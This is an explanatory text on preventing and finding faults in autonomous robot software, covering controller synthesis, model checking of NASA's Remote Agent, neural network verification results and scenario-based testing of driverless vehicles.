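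About a third of all attempts failed because a software package, module or header was missing. This was partly because the models could not edit the build files, where a developer would normally add a dependency. However, most of the missing packages belonged to ROS 1, and the models should have dropped or replaced them. A few of the successes may also be false. Another language model had helped to write the tests, and in five tasks they still passed after the researchers had replaced the code with non-functional content.

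The results improved greatly when the models received the error messages and could try again. After three rounds of repair, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 49.1 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 had solved 47.2 percent. Repairing code with feedback is closer to how people use such tools, and much of the success here is due to the tests. The study didn't include human programmers for comparison, so it can't show whether models introduce more faults than people do.

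Language models do much better at reading robot software. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta, 2026) tested nine models with 1,230 prompts about the structure of three ROS 2 systems and checked the answers against the running systems. On average, 98.22 percent of the answers were correct. A developer could use such a model to find out which nodes publish on a topic before connecting another one, and so avoid the kind of mismatch that Canelas and colleagues describe. The experiment did not test whether developers who use these answers introduce fewer faults, and that question is still open.

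### Deriving a controller from a specification

In controller synthesis, developers specify what the robot must do, and an algorithm derives a controller that does it. They write the specification in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. The algorithm also needs a simplified model of the world, such as a list of regions and the robot's skills for moving between them. It treats the task as a game in which the environment moves and the robot responds (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024, *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*). If the robot has a winning strategy, the algorithm outputs a finite state machine that carries it out. If not, no controller can guarantee the task as specified.

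For unrestricted temporal logic, the computing time grows doubly exponentially with the specification. Many researchers therefore use a restricted form, GR(1), for which the time grows only polynomially. A GR(1) specification has the form "assumptions → guarantees", where the assumptions describe the environment's behaviour and the guarantees describe the system's.

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, use an example in which two devices share a data channel on a chip. The same rules would suit two parcel robots that share a lift. Let r1 and r2 mean that robot 1 or robot 2 requests the lift, g1 and g2 that the controller grants it, and a that the lift is unlocked. The guarantees are:

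- □(r1 → ◇g1) and □(r2 → ◇g2): a robot that requests the lift eventually gets it.
- □(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)): while the lift is locked, neither robot gets it.
- □(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2): the two robots never get it at once.

No controller can satisfy all of these guarantees in every environment. If the caretaker locks the lift permanently, the guarantees conflict, because they require both that a waiting robot eventually gets the lift and that it never does. The developers therefore add the assumption □a, that the lift is always unlocked. A very simple controller that grants the lift to the robots in turn and ignores the lock then satisfies every guarantee in every run where the assumption holds.

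Then the caretaker locks the lift for one step. This makes the left side of the implication false, so the implication is true whatever the right side is, and the specification no longer requires anything of the controller. The table shows what happens if both robots keep requesting the lift. The last column shows a controller for the weaker assumption □◇a, under which the lift may be locked but always becomes available again.

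| Step | Lift | Controller built for □a | Controller built for □◇a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlocked | robot 1 | robot 1 |
| 2 | unlocked | robot 2 | robot 2 |
| 3 | locked | robot 1, which breaks a guarantee | neither |
| 4 | unlocked | robot 2 | robot 1 |

The fault in the first controller is the assumption □a. The code has no programming error, and the algorithm that produced it worked correctly. Georgescu and colleagues warn that developers may choose assumptions because they make synthesis possible rather than because they are true, and □a is such an assumption. An earlier automatic repair of the chip example dropped both the assumption and the rule about locking. In the depot, dropping that rule would let the controller send robots to a locked lift. Georgescu and colleagues' method looks for weaker assumptions first, and in their case studies it found repairs that kept all the original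 guarantees. Even the better controller has no guarantees if the lift breaks down permanently.

The simplified world model can also be wrong. In an example from Meng and Kress-Gazit, a robot must cross a factory through an aisle without entering the same region as an obstacle. The user has assumed that the obstacle is static, but it moves into the aisle, and the robot's only skill for crossing leads through the region the obstacle now occupies. Developers can at least automate some routine parts of a specification. *INPROVF* (2025) gives the example of the rule that one object cannot be in two places at once, which people easily forget to write down because it is obvious.

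### When examples take the place of a specification

Developers cannot specify in temporal logic what a barrier looks like in a camera image. The training images partly serve as the specification of a learned component, so developers try to prevent faults by controlling those images.

The developers start by defining an operating domain, the conditions in which the component has to work. For the parcel robot's camera, these might be the pavements of one town by day and night, in dry weather, rain, fog or light snow. The domain serves the same purpose as the assumptions in synthesis and has the same weakness, because the developers promise nothing outside it. It helps to define the domain by conditions the robot can measure, so "light snow" is a poor limit if none of its sensors can tell light snow from heavy.

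Data requirements then specify which examples the developers need. Four kinds of weather, three of lighting and five of barrier make 60 combinations. Suppose the developers require 300 test pictures of each, kept apart from the training data. If the network makes no mistakes on 300 independent pictures of a combination, the developers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate for that combination is below about 1 percent, because a network with a 1 percent error rate would get them all right only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developers also need training examples of every combination.

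Ordinary driving seldom yields enough pictures of rare cases. If one picture in 20,000 shows a striped barrier in snow at night, collecting 300 of them takes about six million pictures. Developers can stage or simulate such scenes, but the network may then learn some peculiarity of the staging or simulation. The list of 60 combinations also covers only what the developers thought of, so it may not include a case such as a barrier with a coat hung over it.

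The labels also need checking, because the network learns the wrong thing from a picture mislabelled "no barrier". Two people can label every picture independently. If each makes a mistake in 2 percent of the pictures, and the mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only 0.04 percent. But people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pictures, such as a barrier half hidden by a van, so the real figure will be higher. Written instructions help with doubtful cases, for instance by stating whether a barrier lying flat on the ground still counts. Where the two labellers often disagree, the instructions are probably unclear.

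All this makes gaps in the data less likely, but it can't give the kind of guarantee that synthesis provides for the lift controller. A network trained on data that meet every requirement may still misread a picture well inside its operating domain.

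## Finding faults by formal verification

Prevention doesn't stop every fault, so developers have to find the ones that remain. Testers run the software in selected situations and judge how it behaves, whereas formal verification aims to prove that a stated property holds in every situation a mathematical model allows. If the property doesn't hold, the method can often produce a situation that violates it, which helps developers locate the fault. Developers usually use model checking for software that moves in distinct steps, such as a robot's executive layer, but neural networks need different methods.

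### Searching every reachable state

Suppose two parcel robots share a passage that is too narrow for both. Each robot checks whether the passage is empty and, if it is, drives in. A model of this behaviour can leave out wheels, parcels and streets and record only whether each robot is outside, cleared (it has looked and found the passage empty) or inside. The property to verify is □¬(inside₁ ∧ inside₂), meaning the robots are never inside together.

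A model checker starts with both robots outside and lists every state that a single step by either robot can produce. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. In this model it soon finds a state in which both robots are inside, because each looked before the other entered. It reports the path to that state as a counterexample: robot 1 looks, robot 2 looks, robot 1 enters, robot 2 enters. On the street, the collision would happen only if both robots looked at nearly the same moment, so testers might run them for weeks without seeing it.

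The developers can repair the program by making each robot look and enter in a single step that the other robot can't interrupt. The new model has only three reachable states, and none has both robots inside, so the checker has proved the property for that model.

SPIN, a widely used model checker, can also check that something eventually happens, as Holzmann explains in *Using SPIN*. For example, it can check that a waiting robot eventually gets through the passage. If the check fails, the counterexample is an endless loop, such as robot 1 going back and forth while robot 2 waits.

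The main difficulty is the number of states, because each new component multiplies it:

| What the model includes | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Two robots, each outside, cleared or inside | 3² = 9 |
| The same, with a battery level from 0 to 100 for each robot | (3 × 101)² = 91,809 |
| The same, with one of 50 locations for each robot | (3 × 101 × 50)² ≈ 230 million |
| Ten such robots instead of two | (3 × 101 × 50)¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁴¹ |

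At a billion states a second, searching all the combinations in the last row would take about 2 × 10²⁵ years. Usually only some combinations are reachable, and checkers can skip many orderings of steps that don't affect each other. Developers can also simplify the model. If only "enough charge" and "not enough charge" matter, the third row shrinks to (3 × 2 × 50)² = 90,000 combinations.

*Flight Guidance System Validation Using SPIN* reports that an exhaustive search was impossible for an aircraft's flight guidance system, so the researchers used a partial one. A partial search can still find faults, but it cannot prove that there are none.

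Another option is statistical model checking, which runs the model many times at random to estimate the probability that a property holds. *Quantitative Risk Assessment in the Design of Resilient Systems* (Mediouni, Dragomir and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to the control software of a planetary rover. By a standard bound, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate that probability to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, however many states the model has. However, a rare fault may not occur in any of the runs unless the sampling deliberately favours rare events.

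### What NASA checked in the Remote Agent

The best-documented case of model checking in an autonomous system is the Remote Agent, which NASA flew on its Deep Space One probe in 1999. It had a planner that turned mission goals into sequences of tasks, an executive that carried out the tasks by commanding the spacecraft, and a diagnosis engine. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked part of the executive in April and May 1997, while the software was still in development, and describe the work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

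The executive ran many tasks at once, and these could conflict. One might need a camera on while another needed it off. Each task therefore had to lock any property it needed, such as "camera on", in a shared table. A background program called the daemon compared this table with a database of actual conditions on board. If the camera failed while a task depended on it, the daemon had to interrupt that task. The daemon stayed idle until the table or the database changed.

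The researchers rewrote this part of the executive in SPIN's modelling language, reducing about 3,000 lines of LISP to 500. They limited the number of tasks and properties, and left out most details that didn't concern the locks. They then checked two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- □(property broken → ◇tasks informed): if a locked property stops being true, every task that relies on it eventually ends, on its own or because the daemon aborts it.

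SPIN found five faults. One violated the requirement on releasing locks, three violated the requirement on broken properties, and one only made some code run twice. The lock fault arose because the daemon could interrupt a task while it was releasing a lock, and the lock then stayed in place. The programmers had protected all the code except the release itself against such interruptions.

One of the other faults had the same form as the collision in the passage. Before sleeping, the daemon checked a counter to see whether anything had changed while it was working. If a change came after this check but before the daemon fell asleep, the daemon missed it and stayed asleep. The researchers suggested making the check and the sleep a single uninterruptible step.

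Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks. The executive's programmers said that they would probably not have found these errors otherwise. Every error in the model was also in the LISP code, but the researchers had simplified the program informally to build the model, so even an exhaustive search of it could have missed errors in the code.

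### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space One on the morning of Monday, 17 May 1999. It had achieved 70 percent of the experiment's objectives by 7 a.m. on Tuesday, when its operators noticed that it had not carried out a command. The executive was stuck, although the spacecraft and the rest of the agent were working normally.

Two tasks in the executive were waiting for each other. Each was supposed to wake the other by signalling an event, and a counter recorded how many signals had arrived. The table shows the failure, with invented counter values:

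| Step | Task A | Task B | Counter for A's event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sees that the counter hasn't changed | still working | 4 |
| 2 | about to wait | signals A's event | 5 |
| 3 | starts to wait, too late for the signal | still working | 5 |
| 4 | waiting | waits for a signal from A | 5 |

The deadlock could occur only if B signalled in the short gap between A checking the count and starting to wait. If B had signalled before the check, A would have seen the new count and continued, and if B had signalled after the wait began, the signal would have woken A. In more than 300 hours of system-level testing, B had never signalled in that gap.

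The operators interrupted the experiment and had found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon. On Friday, a new six-hour run achieved the remaining objectives. The operators wrote a patch but did not send it to the probe, because they had not tested it enough and thought the fault was very unlikely to recur.

Havelund and colleagues meanwhile tried to find the fault without the operators' help. They received the source code on the Friday and knew only that the failure concerned communication between a planner process and an executive process. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled them in Java, and on Sunday a tool that translated Java for SPIN reported the deadlock. It is unclear whether the tool would have found the fault in the whole program, because members of both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997 and so knew where to look.

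The fault had the same structure as one the researchers had found in the daemon two years earlier, for which they had proposed a remedy. They give two reasons why the first check did not prevent the failure. It was meant to evaluate the method rather than to validate the agent, and a full check would have needed far more resources. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the check had ended.

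A proof therefore covers only the code in the model, as it was when the model was built. Verifying part of a program can still be worthwhile, as it was in 1997, when 12 weeks of work found four concurrency errors. With little extra work, the developers could also have searched the rest of the executive for places where a task checks a counter and then waits, and adopted a coding rule to cover later additions. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this would have been fault prevention based on a recorded fault. The case fits the 2005 finding that developers rely on avoidance without applying it intensively enough, although a single experiment can't show how common this was.

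The 12 weeks are also part of the explanation. If the effort grew in proportion to the code, which is optimistic, a program of 100,000 lines would take 400 person-weeks to model. Havelund and colleagues responded by automating the work, with one tool to translate Java and another to simplify the program. Their hand-made model of the deadlock kept the number of states small by using counters that ran from 0 to 2 and then restarted. Four such counters have 81 combinations, compared with 4.3 billion if each could run up to 255. But after three signals in a row, a counter returns to its old value, and a task that checks it detects no change. The simplification tool instead replaced the counters with statements such as "the task's copy equals the event's counter" and worked out how each program step affected them. The resulting model includes everything the original program can do, so a property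 proved for the model also holds for the program. It may also include behaviour that the program can't show, which causes false alarms. GenoM's verification templates reduce the same manual work for robots.

### Proving something about a neural network

The Remote Agent's executive had a modest number of states once the researchers had simplified it. A neural network calculates with continuous numbers, so nobody can list all its inputs. A verifier instead tries to prove that every input in a given region produces an output with a given property.

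Suppose a very small network sets the parcel robot's speed between two doors. Its input x is the fraction of the way the robot has covered, from 0 to 1. The network has one ReLU neuron, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

- h = max(0, 2x − 1)
- speed = 0.5 + x − h, in metres per second

The robot speeds up in the first half and slows down in the second. The property is that its speed never exceeds 1.2.

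The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network. Since x lies between 0 and 1, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and h lies between 0 and 1. The method's upper limit for the speed is therefore 0.5 + 1 − 0 = 1.5, which is too high to prove the property. The limit is too high because it combines x = 1 with h = 0, although x = 1 always gives h = 1.

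A better method keeps track of how h depends on x. For every x, h is at least half of 2x − 1, or x − 0.5. The speed is therefore at most 0.5 + x − (x − 0.5) = 1.0, which proves the property. Modern verifiers automatically adjust the slopes of such lower bounds to tighten the resulting limit.

If the bound is still too loose, the verifier can split the region and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. For x up to 0.5, the neuron gives 0 and the speed is 0.5 + x, so it is at most 1.0. For x above 0.5, the neuron gives 2x − 1 and the speed is 1.5 − x, which is also at most 1.0.

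Constraint solving instead searches the same two cases for an input that breaks the rule. In the first case, a speed above 1.2 would require x > 0.7, but x is at most 0.5. In the second, it would require x < 0.3, but x is at least 0.5. No such input exists, so the property holds. If the speed limit were 0.9, the solver would find x = 0.5 as a counterexample.

One neuron gives two cases, and 300 neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds show that many neurons are always on or always off in the given region, so the verifier doesn't have to split those into two cases.

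### What verifiers could do in 2026

An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a region, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent.

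That figure says little about how safe the networks are, because a counterexample counts as a solution too. Of the 3,164 solutions, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. Nearly a third of all the problems also concern very small networks that classify sentences, and the winner solved every one. Without them its rate is 91 percent. The results differ a good deal between tasks:

| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
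|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying small pictures into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying larger pictures (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying pictures with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The network with 138 million parameters posed no problem in these 18 cases, though some of them let only a few pixels vary. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but their calculations are harder to bound tightly.

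For pictures, verifiers usually check local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer when the pixels of one test picture vary by a small amount. The results for traffic signs are the most worrying for driverless cars. Two of the three networks classified over 95 percent of the German test signs correctly, yet the winning tool found a variation that changed the network's answer in 36 of the 45 problems, and no tool proved robustness in any of them.

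Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained this way to classify small pictures of ten kinds of object. One of them classified 83.5 percent of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For 66.0 percent, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays correct if each colour value changes by up to 2/255, which a person would hardly notice. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the two figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

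Verifiers can also contain faults. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. The designers of that set had removed pictures for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so its perfect score here is somewhat doubtful.

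The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers on the main track, although its developers had a language model write it in two months. The organisers eventually want verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Developers would then no longer have to trust the verifier itself.

### What a proof leaves out

The requirement that the camera recognises pedestrians is harder to write as a formula than the speed limit in the small example. The formula would have to state, for every possible combination of pixel values, whether the picture shows a pedestrian, and a formula that did this could replace the network.

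Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from a picture that a person has labelled, but it covers much less. A network that classified every picture as "no pedestrian" would be perfectly robust around each picture of an empty street. New camera images will almost certainly lie outside all the small regions that a verifier has examined, even if a person would think they look similar to the labelled pictures.

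Regions with a physical meaning can be just as small. One set of problems in the competition concerns an indoor robot whose camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree, while it looks at an object. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. At that scale, however, covering one metre of travel in one direction takes 50,000 separate proofs for each object.

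The model must also match the robot. The 1997 researchers acknowledged that a model of the executive can omit the detail that causes a deadlock. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round, so a neural network's weights don't fully determine what it does. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on how the computer does the calculation.

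### Verifying a small part, or the whole loop

Many researchers accept these limits and verify only the part of the system where a property is easy to state. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) proposes separating the logical decision-making component from continuous motor control, because methods that treat both together scale poorly as the decisions become more complex. A model checker examines the decisions, and engineers analyse the continuous part separately.

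For the parcel robot, the property might be that the decisional layer never orders the robot to drive on once it has received the report "pedestrian ahead". Engineers can state this property without defining a pedestrian in pixels. A safety bag, the small checker that blocks dangerous commands, also suits the method because its rules are few and explicit. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition have five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can express a dangerous situation directly in those terms.

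Other researchers verify the closed loop, which means the network together with a model of how the vehicle responds to it. They look for a set of states S with two properties:

- No state in S breaks a safety rule.
- If the system is in S now, the controller's next action keeps it in S.

A system that starts in S therefore stays safe for as long as the model holds, because the second property applies again after every step. This result is much stronger than robustness around a few pictures. The competition winner settled all 12 problems of this type, with six proofs and six counterexamples, but the systems had only two to six state variables. The winner also settled 80 problems about the stability of a simplified drone, 68 of them with a proof. In those problems, a second neural network approximated the drone's motion, so the proofs hold for the real drone only as far as the approximation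 is accurate.

Verification can include a camera by modelling it with a generator, a network that produces pictures from a few numbers. For an aircraft moving along a taxiway, researchers joined such a generator to the network that steers by camera. The combined network takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The task in this set of 60 problems was to show that the steering stays close to a simpler model, and nine of the tools solved them all. The property is now stated in metres and degrees instead of pixels, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a wet taxiway with reflections if the generator never learned to draw one.

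Verifying only a small part of a system leaves a similar gap, because the proof does not cover errors in the inputs that part receives. If the parcel robot's camera network misses a pedestrian, the decisional layer receives no report and can order the robot to drive on without violating the property that the model checker proved.

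## Finding faults by testing and simulation

A tester can check whether the parcel robot's camera network misses pedestrians by putting a dummy in front of the robot and seeing whether it stops. Such a test runs the actual software, including the parts that nobody can specify completely.

### From one function to the street

Developers usually test in stages, each using more of the real machine. For the parcel robot, a unit test might check the function that adds up the length of a route. The test takes milliseconds, and if it fails, the fault is probably in that function. In simulation, the complete software drives a simulated robot through a simulated town, which exposes faults between modules, such as two modules that define "arrived" differently. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the software runs on the robot's own computer with some real sensors or motors, and a simulator supplies the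 rest. A planner that was fast enough on a desktop may miss its deadlines on the robot's computer. A field trial adds real conditions such as wet leaves, reflections and passers-by.

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine experts from nine companies that develop or test driverless vehicles. Eight described testing in stages. Their teams use simulation to test large numbers of scenarios, including rare or dangerous ones. Closed test tracks add real vehicles and sensors, and public roads add encounters that the simulation may not represent. Teams return to earlier stages when the software changes. Seven of the nine experts were the researchers' own contacts, so the study is better evidence of how such companies work than of how common each practice is.

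Remote Agent went through similar stages before its flight on Deep Space One. Its developers used six test beds:

| Test bed | Equipment | Speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstation | ordinary computer, the team's own simulators | 35 × real time | under 300, planner only |
| Babybed and Radbed | ordinary processor (Babybed) or flight processor (Radbed), the team's own simulators | up to 7 × real time | over 300 |
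| Papabed | flight processor, official spacecraft simulators | real time | 10 |
| Hotbench | flight processor, some spare flight hardware | real time | 10 |
| DS1 testbed | flight processor, some spare flight hardware | real time | 2 |

The Remote Agent team had about 600 tests, and it repeated the larger sets for each of six software releases. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team could fit only ten tests into four weeks on one of the most realistic test beds. The team relied on less realistic test beds because Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of message with the spacecraft's other software on every test bed, and only the realism of the replies differed.

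The team found most of the faults on the cheap test beds. They repaired over 800 bugs in six months, then ran six unusual scenarios on the Papabed and found no more. But some problems appeared only on more realistic hardware. Remote Agent was written in Lisp, and some functions that Lisp needed were missing or behaved differently on the spacecraft's operating system.

### Judging a plan without a correct answer to compare

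A test also needs an oracle, a procedure for deciding whether the behaviour was correct. A tester can work out the length of a route by hand, but a delivery has no single correct course. The robot may take either of two streets, and may pass a pram or wait behind it. Comparing each run with a recorded good one will reject many acceptable deliveries, while checking only that the parcel arrived will accept a robot that drove through a flower bed.

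This oracle problem was severe for Remote Agent's planner because it had billions of possible inputs and outputs. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes two oracles. The first checked whether the planner produced a plan within the time limit. The second checked the plan against rules that every correct plan had to satisfy.

Feather and Smith explain in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* how the second one worked. A program loaded the plan into a database and ran each rule as a query. One rule required an idle period after every period of ion engine thrust. Suppose a plan has the engine thrusting from 2:00 to 5:00, idle until 7:00 and thrusting again until the plan ends at 9:00. The query finds an idle period after the first thrust but none after the second, so the plan fails. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes.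 Checking is much easier than planning because the checker examines one finished plan, while the planner must search through a great many possible ones.

A translator produced most of the queries from the planner's own model of the spacecraft, which contained over 200 constraints. These queries could detect plans that violated the model but not errors in the model itself, because the translator would copy any wrong constraint into the queries. The team therefore wrote a second, smaller set of requirements and asked spacecraft engineers to check them in English. Smith and colleagues concede that these requirements could still be incomplete or mistranslated.

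A plan can also satisfy a rule simply because the rule never applies. For example, if a rule requires an idle period with every thrust, a plan in which the engine never thrusts satisfies it. The tool therefore reported which rules a plan had exercised.

The oracles could detect that a plan had failed but not identify the cause, so the testers could not tell from the results whether fifty failures had fifty causes or one. A full cycle of 289 planner tests took nearly six work-weeks, though running the planner and the oracles took only about half a day of that. Updating and debugging the tests took three weeks, mainly because the planner's inputs and interfaces kept changing. Most of the remaining time went into reviewing results and handling bug reports.

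### Choosing 289 cases out of billions

The testers described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the start time and the health of the camera, and picked a few values for each. One set of 119 tests started from an input known to work and changed one parameter at a time, which made failures easy to trace. Another set of 126 tests covered every possible pair of values.

Covering every pair of conditions takes few tests. Suppose the parcel robot can drive by day or night, on dry or wet ground, and empty or loaded. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair: day-dry-empty, day-wet-loaded, night-dry-loaded and night-wet-empty. These tests would miss a fault that appears only when a loaded robot drives on wet ground at night.

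The tests that changed one value found 104 bugs in Remote Agent's planner, and the tests of pairs found another 25. A further 64 were found through separate interface tests or by chance during development. The tests of pairs missed at least one bug that depended on three values together: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the duration of a turn.

The tests also missed faults outside the chosen ranges. The testers had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some could take over an hour. Then, two months before the flight, the Deep Space One project imposed new restrictions, and the team replaced the planned six-day mission with a two-day one. This removed the slack between activities, and the planner began to run out of time. It was too late to extend the whole test suite, so the team worked out by hand 25 start times at which the plan's structure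 would change and ran 88 tests around them. They found two more bugs and estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of start times.

The planner showed no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues write that they had no objective measure of its reliability and thought the tests had probably left gaps.

### Comparing two related runs

Metamorphic testing also addresses the oracle problem. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, even if nobody knows the correct output.

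A tester can find some faults in a route planner without knowing how long the fastest route takes, because closing a street can never reduce that time. Suppose the parcel robot's planner reports 14 minutes to the pharmacy, then 12 after the tester closes a street. At least one answer is wrong, because any route open after the closure was also open before it. If the planner deliberately stops its search early to save time, such a result may be an accepted weakness rather than a bug, so the tester might allow a difference of a minute or so.

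The choice of relation determines which faults the test can find. When the robot's map update never reaches the planner, the answer stays at 14 minutes whichever street the tester closes, so the test passes. A second relation, that the new route must avoid the closed street, exposes the fault as soon as the tester closes a street on the old route. The same idea works for cameras, since a slightly darker picture of a barrier should still yield "barrier", although a network that answered "barrier" to every picture would also pass that test.

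### Invalid inputs and badly timed requests

Robustness tests give a component invalid or unexpected input. The simplest oracle is whether it crashes. Testing one component alone is fast, but a crash matters less if the rest of the robot can never produce the input that causes it. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, present a method called RIOT that traces such a crash to the system's external inputs:

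1. Testers replay recorded messages to the component and replace some values with unusual ones, such as −1 or "not a number", until it crashes.
2. A program reduces the recording to the few messages needed for the crash, identifies the values that matter and derives a rule for when the crash occurs.
3. The testers vary the external inputs and use statistics to see which of them affect those values.
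4. An optimisation algorithm adjusts these inputs to bring the internal values closer to the ones that cause the crash.

Katz and colleagues tried this on the navigation software of the Husky, a wheeled rover. They reduced a recording of a few thousand messages to a single map update, which crashed the software if the product of its x and y values was negative or very large. The destination was one of the external inputs that affected x and y. The algorithm then found that ordinary-looking destinations in a narrow strip at the lower edge of the map caused the crash. Random testing would have needed about 60,000 tests for a 90 percent chance of hitting this strip.

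The example shows that the method can work, but it did not expose a danger in the Husky as sold. The robot's original software ignores this kind of map update, so no destination could have triggered the fault until Katz and colleagues modified the software for the demonstration.

A valid request can also be dangerous if it comes at the wrong moment, such as an order to drive fast while a robot's arm is extended. In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues at LAAS tested whether the functional layer of a rover called Dala could protect itself against such requests. They made 300 variants of a normal mission script by randomly deleting, inserting or reordering requests. The executive rejected seven as obviously faulty. The researchers ran the other 293 on a simulated rover because a real one might have damaged itself.

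The oracle consisted of 21 safety properties. Some required one activity to finish before another could start, and others prohibited two activities from running together. For each request, the oracle used the recorded messages to check whether the software should have blocked or interrupted something, and whether it had. Because the oracle worked from recordings, the researchers could correct it and repeat only the analysis, which took half an hour, without rerunning the scripts, which took about 25 hours.

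The tests covered three versions of the software. One used standard GenoM, the code generator described earlier, which enforced only two of the four groups of properties. The other two, BIP-A and its corrected successor BIP-B, used BIP, a framework for formally verified designs.

| Version | Runs that hung | Runs with any problem | Good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenoM | 74 | 76 | 74.1% |
| BIP-A | 42 | 80 | 72.7% |
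| BIP-B | 1 | 12 | 95.9% |

In BIP-A, the tests showed that the developers had accidentally left out the connector that enforced one group of properties. The one hang in BIP-B came from a defect in the code generator, which made the running program differ from the model the developers had proved correct.

The oracle had wrongly classified the other 11 bad runs of BIP-B. It observed messages only at the edge of the software, so it could get the order of two nearly simultaneous events wrong. Without these errors, BIP-B had 292 good runs out of 293. Powell and colleagues warn that the same delay in observing events could also make a dangerous response look correct, and nobody would investigate a run that appeared to pass.

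### Searching for a collision

Scenario-based testing of driverless vehicles starts from situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Song and colleagues report that companies take these scenarios from regulations, experts and recorded drives, or generate them artificially. A scenario with six parameters and ten values for each has a million variants, which would take almost a year to simulate one after another at 30 seconds each.

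Search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones:

1. Describe the scenario by parameters, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed and the distance at which the pedestrian appears.
2. Run some random variants and give each a danger score, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian.
3. Keep the variants with the smallest gaps, change their parameters a little and run them again.
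4. Continue until there is a collision or the time runs out, and save the parameters and the simulator's random seed for replay.

Suppose the smallest gap in the first round is three metres, with the pedestrian appearing 18 metres ahead at dusk. The next round tries 16 and 20 metres and slightly different light. If 16 metres reduces the gap to one metre, the search continues from there. The last step of RIOT works similarly, with the distance to a crash rule as its score. After a collision, the developers replay the run to find the cause, then replay it again after the repair to check that the fault is gone.

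A search that looks only for small gaps will drift towards collisions that braking can't prevent, which reveal little about the software. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly, so it can't stop in time if a pedestrian appears five metres ahead. The testers therefore have to decide which collisions the car should have avoided, which is the oracle problem again. Because the search looks for dangerous encounters on purpose, 40 collisions in 1,000 runs doesn't mean that 4 percent of such encounters on the road would end in a collision.

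*Drivora* (2026) offers a shared platform for this kind of testing. It includes 12 driving systems, gives existing search methods a common format for scenarios, and can run many simulations in parallel or put several autonomous vehicles in the same simulation. *Drivora* leaves a comprehensive comparison of systems and search methods to future work, so it does not yet show which method finds the most faults.

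### How far to trust the simulator

An inaccurate simulator can produce collisions that wouldn't happen in reality and miss ones that would. One expert interviewed by Song and colleagues pointed out that simulation can't expose hardware failures, delays and other physical effects. Another observed that traditional driving software could often work from an explicit model of the objects around the car, while learned systems depend on large amounts of sensor data. A simulator could test the traditional software by reporting "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", but it has to produce realistic camera images to test a learned system.

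Developers can replay images from real drives, but these are valid only as long as the car behaves as it did in the recording. If the new software brakes earlier, the camera should see something that nobody recorded. A generative world model, a neural network trained on recorded drives, can produce the missing images from the previous ones and the car's actions. It can also vary the weather or add a cyclist. But its training data has the fewest examples of the unusual scenes that testers most want to simulate. If a generated pedestrian fades away between two images and the car drives on, testers cannot tell whether it would have stopped for a real one.

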